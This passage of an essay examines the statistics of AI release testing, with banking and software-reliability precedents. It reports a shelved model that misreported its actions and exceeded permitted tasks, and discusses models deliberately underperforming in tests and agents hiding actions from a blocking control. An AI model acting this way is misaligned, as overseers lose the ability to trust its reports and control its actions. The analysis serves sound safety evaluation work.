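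Company frameworks mostly describe thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also define dangerous capabilities in words. These thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it does something harmful, which is what a tail failure rate measures. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model. This works like a release rule, but the description gives no failure rate for passing.

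Published results often lack the information needed to compute a limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers. The review found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none that gave the dependence between trials.

The same paper shows that even exact counts can be unclear. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an older model, gave answers more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. The exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. However, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The report therefore lacks the failure rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

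Benchmarks have the same weakness. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, so few of the 210 could support an estimate of expected shortfall that adds anything to the failure rate.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

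According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions.

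None of these accounts includes a failure rate, the number of test runs, an interval or the threshold that the model missed. OpenAI may have had all of these internally, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the model missed the threshold by a wide margin or by so little that a repeated test could reverse the result. They also can't check whether later versions face the same threshold.

Eastern Eye reports that in AISI's tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. If that set contained 46 or fewer independent runs, GPT-5.5's result would be compatible with its successor's 6.3% rate. AISI also tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rates don't describe the system that users received.

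Stopping a release takes much less evidence than allowing one. With a tolerance of 1%, four failures in 100 runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is too high, while showing that it is low enough takes at least 299 runs. The difference grows for rarer harms. If the tolerance is one in a million, a single failure in a test of 51,000 runs is enough to show that the rate is too high, while allowing the release would take about three million runs without a failure.

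### Precedents in banking and software

Banking already has a binding rule based on expected shortfall. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2019 Basel standard, which uses expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes to set how much capital banks with internal models must hold against market losses. The standard replaced a rule based on the threshold for the worst 1% of outcomes. The European Union and the United Kingdom aim to apply it from January 2027.

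Supervisors check a bank's model by counting the days on which losses exceeded the forecast tail threshold. In the standard check, the bank forecasts, for each of 250 trading days, a threshold that losses should exceed only 1% of the time. Up to four breaches count as acceptable, and five or more lead to higher capital requirements. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches. A model whose thresholds are exceeded twice as often as they should be has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

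Supervisors count breaches because each day gives a yes-or-no result, and they can compare the total with a binomial distribution. Expected shortfall is harder to verify afterwards. Ye and colleagues note that it is not *elicitable*, meaning that no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone can guarantee the true value the best average score. Scoring rules do exist for expected shortfall and the tail threshold together, and separate tests compare the losses beyond the threshold with the forecast. Ye and colleagues derive their finite-sample guarantee for a substitute measure of breaches and their size, not for expected shortfall itself.

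This difficulty applies only partly to a release test. A bank's portfolio and the market change every day, so each forecast has just one outcome. A tester, however, can run a frozen AI agent thousands of times under the same conditions and use the finite-sample limits on its expected shortfall. After release, the agent's users and tasks change, so monitoring its expected shortfall is more like checking a bank's forecasts. A developer who wants a check that others can repeat could therefore track how often losses exceed a fixed severity, as bank supervisors do.

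The consequences of an error also differ, because some harms from an AI system can't be reversed. When a bank's model understates risk, the bank has to hold more capital, and supervisors can correct the requirement later. The banking rules don't automatically extend to AI systems either. Srivastava (2026) notes in *R-BED* that the model-risk guidance US bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

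Safety-critical software is a less encouraging precedent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of such software. A common target for aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 systems running at once.

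Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs. If each of two programs failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, they would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments can't confirm this independence at such low failure rates. Programs written by different teams may fail on the same difficult inputs.

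Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed how little a clean record implies about the future. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability that $n$ clean runs will be followed by $n$ more is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is close to one half for large $n$. A tester with no other evidence can thus be reasonably confident only about a future much shorter than the test.

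AI developers can run more tests than aircraft engineers could. If an agent's task takes an hour, 1,000 copies can complete three million runs in about four months, enough for a limit of one in a million. But that limit requires three million independent scenarios, and a tester who repeats a few thousand scenarios learns mostly about those. Developers will probably run short of varied, realistic tests before they run short of computing time.

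### Permission, refusal or one part of the evidence

Under some proposals, test results would directly determine whether a system is released. READY and EnterpriseVal both have explicit thresholds for approval, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on which measures to use for release gates in different settings. With an exact limit, such a gate controls the probability of a false release. It also makes a bad result harder to explain away.

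The main objection is that this control applies only to the tested conditions. A developer may also improve the system only on the kinds of input in the test. Fresh test cases from an independent organisation and a gradual release both reduce this problem. If a failure is tolerable and easy to detect, the developer can first allow a few thousand uses, check a random sample of them and widen access only if the upper limit stays below the tolerance. Those uses come from real deployment, although the first customers may differ from later ones. The European Commission's code lists gradual access based on monitoring as an example of a safety measure.

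Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show that a system has a dangerous capability but can't show that it lacks one, because better tools, further training or a different prompt may reveal it later. They conclude that evaluations should count as evidence for stopping a release but not as the main reason for allowing one. They are most pessimistic about autonomous systems that might deliberately perform badly in a test.

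This argument is strongest for capabilities, where an attacker needs only one successful method, and weaker for failure rates in ordinary use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can make statistical predictions about tasks from the same set as the test, and an exact upper limit is such a prediction. They also accept that evaluators who are better than attackers could in principle assess the risk of misuse. They object to inferring real-world behavior from test results, so their objection is weaker where a developer can sample real-world use directly.

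If tests could only block a release, developers would also need some other basis for allowing one. Srivastava proposes a record in which test results are one part of the evidence. It covers the complete system, including its permissions and human checks, and each piece of evidence expires after a set time or when a relevant component changes. The record separates the probability of a technical failure $F$ from the probability that the failure leads to harm $H$ despite the controls:

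$$P(F\text{ and }H)=P(F)\,P(H\mid F).$$

This separation can save many runs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a failure, and a control that blocks dangerous actions stops all 60 failures that testers deliberately create. The failure rate is then at most 0.37% and the control misses at most 6.0% of failures, each with 97.5% confidence. Together, these bounds imply that the rate of harmful failures is at most 0.022% with 95% confidence. Establishing the same bound by testing the whole system would take about 13,600 runs without a harmful failure.

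The formula requires the 60 created failures to resemble the ones the agent would really cause, but it doesn't require the agent and the control to fail independently. An agent that hides its actions from the control may fail rarely but get past the control almost every time it does, and then the true $P(H\mid F)$ is close to 1. Butler and Finelli's objection to backup programs applies here too, because a tester can't check rare joint failures without observing many of them.

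Combining different kinds of evidence doesn't remove the problem of scale either. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it can support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extremely high reliability for complex software. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the proposed method empirically. A weak test can also go unnoticed among the other material in a record of this kind, unless the record's rules treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse release.

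The three positions conflict less once the type of harm is clear. For a harm that is fairly common, limited in size and measurable on real traffic, such as unsupported statements in a bank's reports, an exact limit is a sound basis for a binding decision to release or refuse. For a rare catastrophe, a failed test is still a sufficient reason to refuse release, but a test of feasible size with no failures can't show that the risk is low enough to justify release on its own. The remaining justification has to come from restrictions that hold whatever the system tries to do, such as missing permissions or a hard spending limit. Testers need to attack these restrictions as seriously as they test the system.
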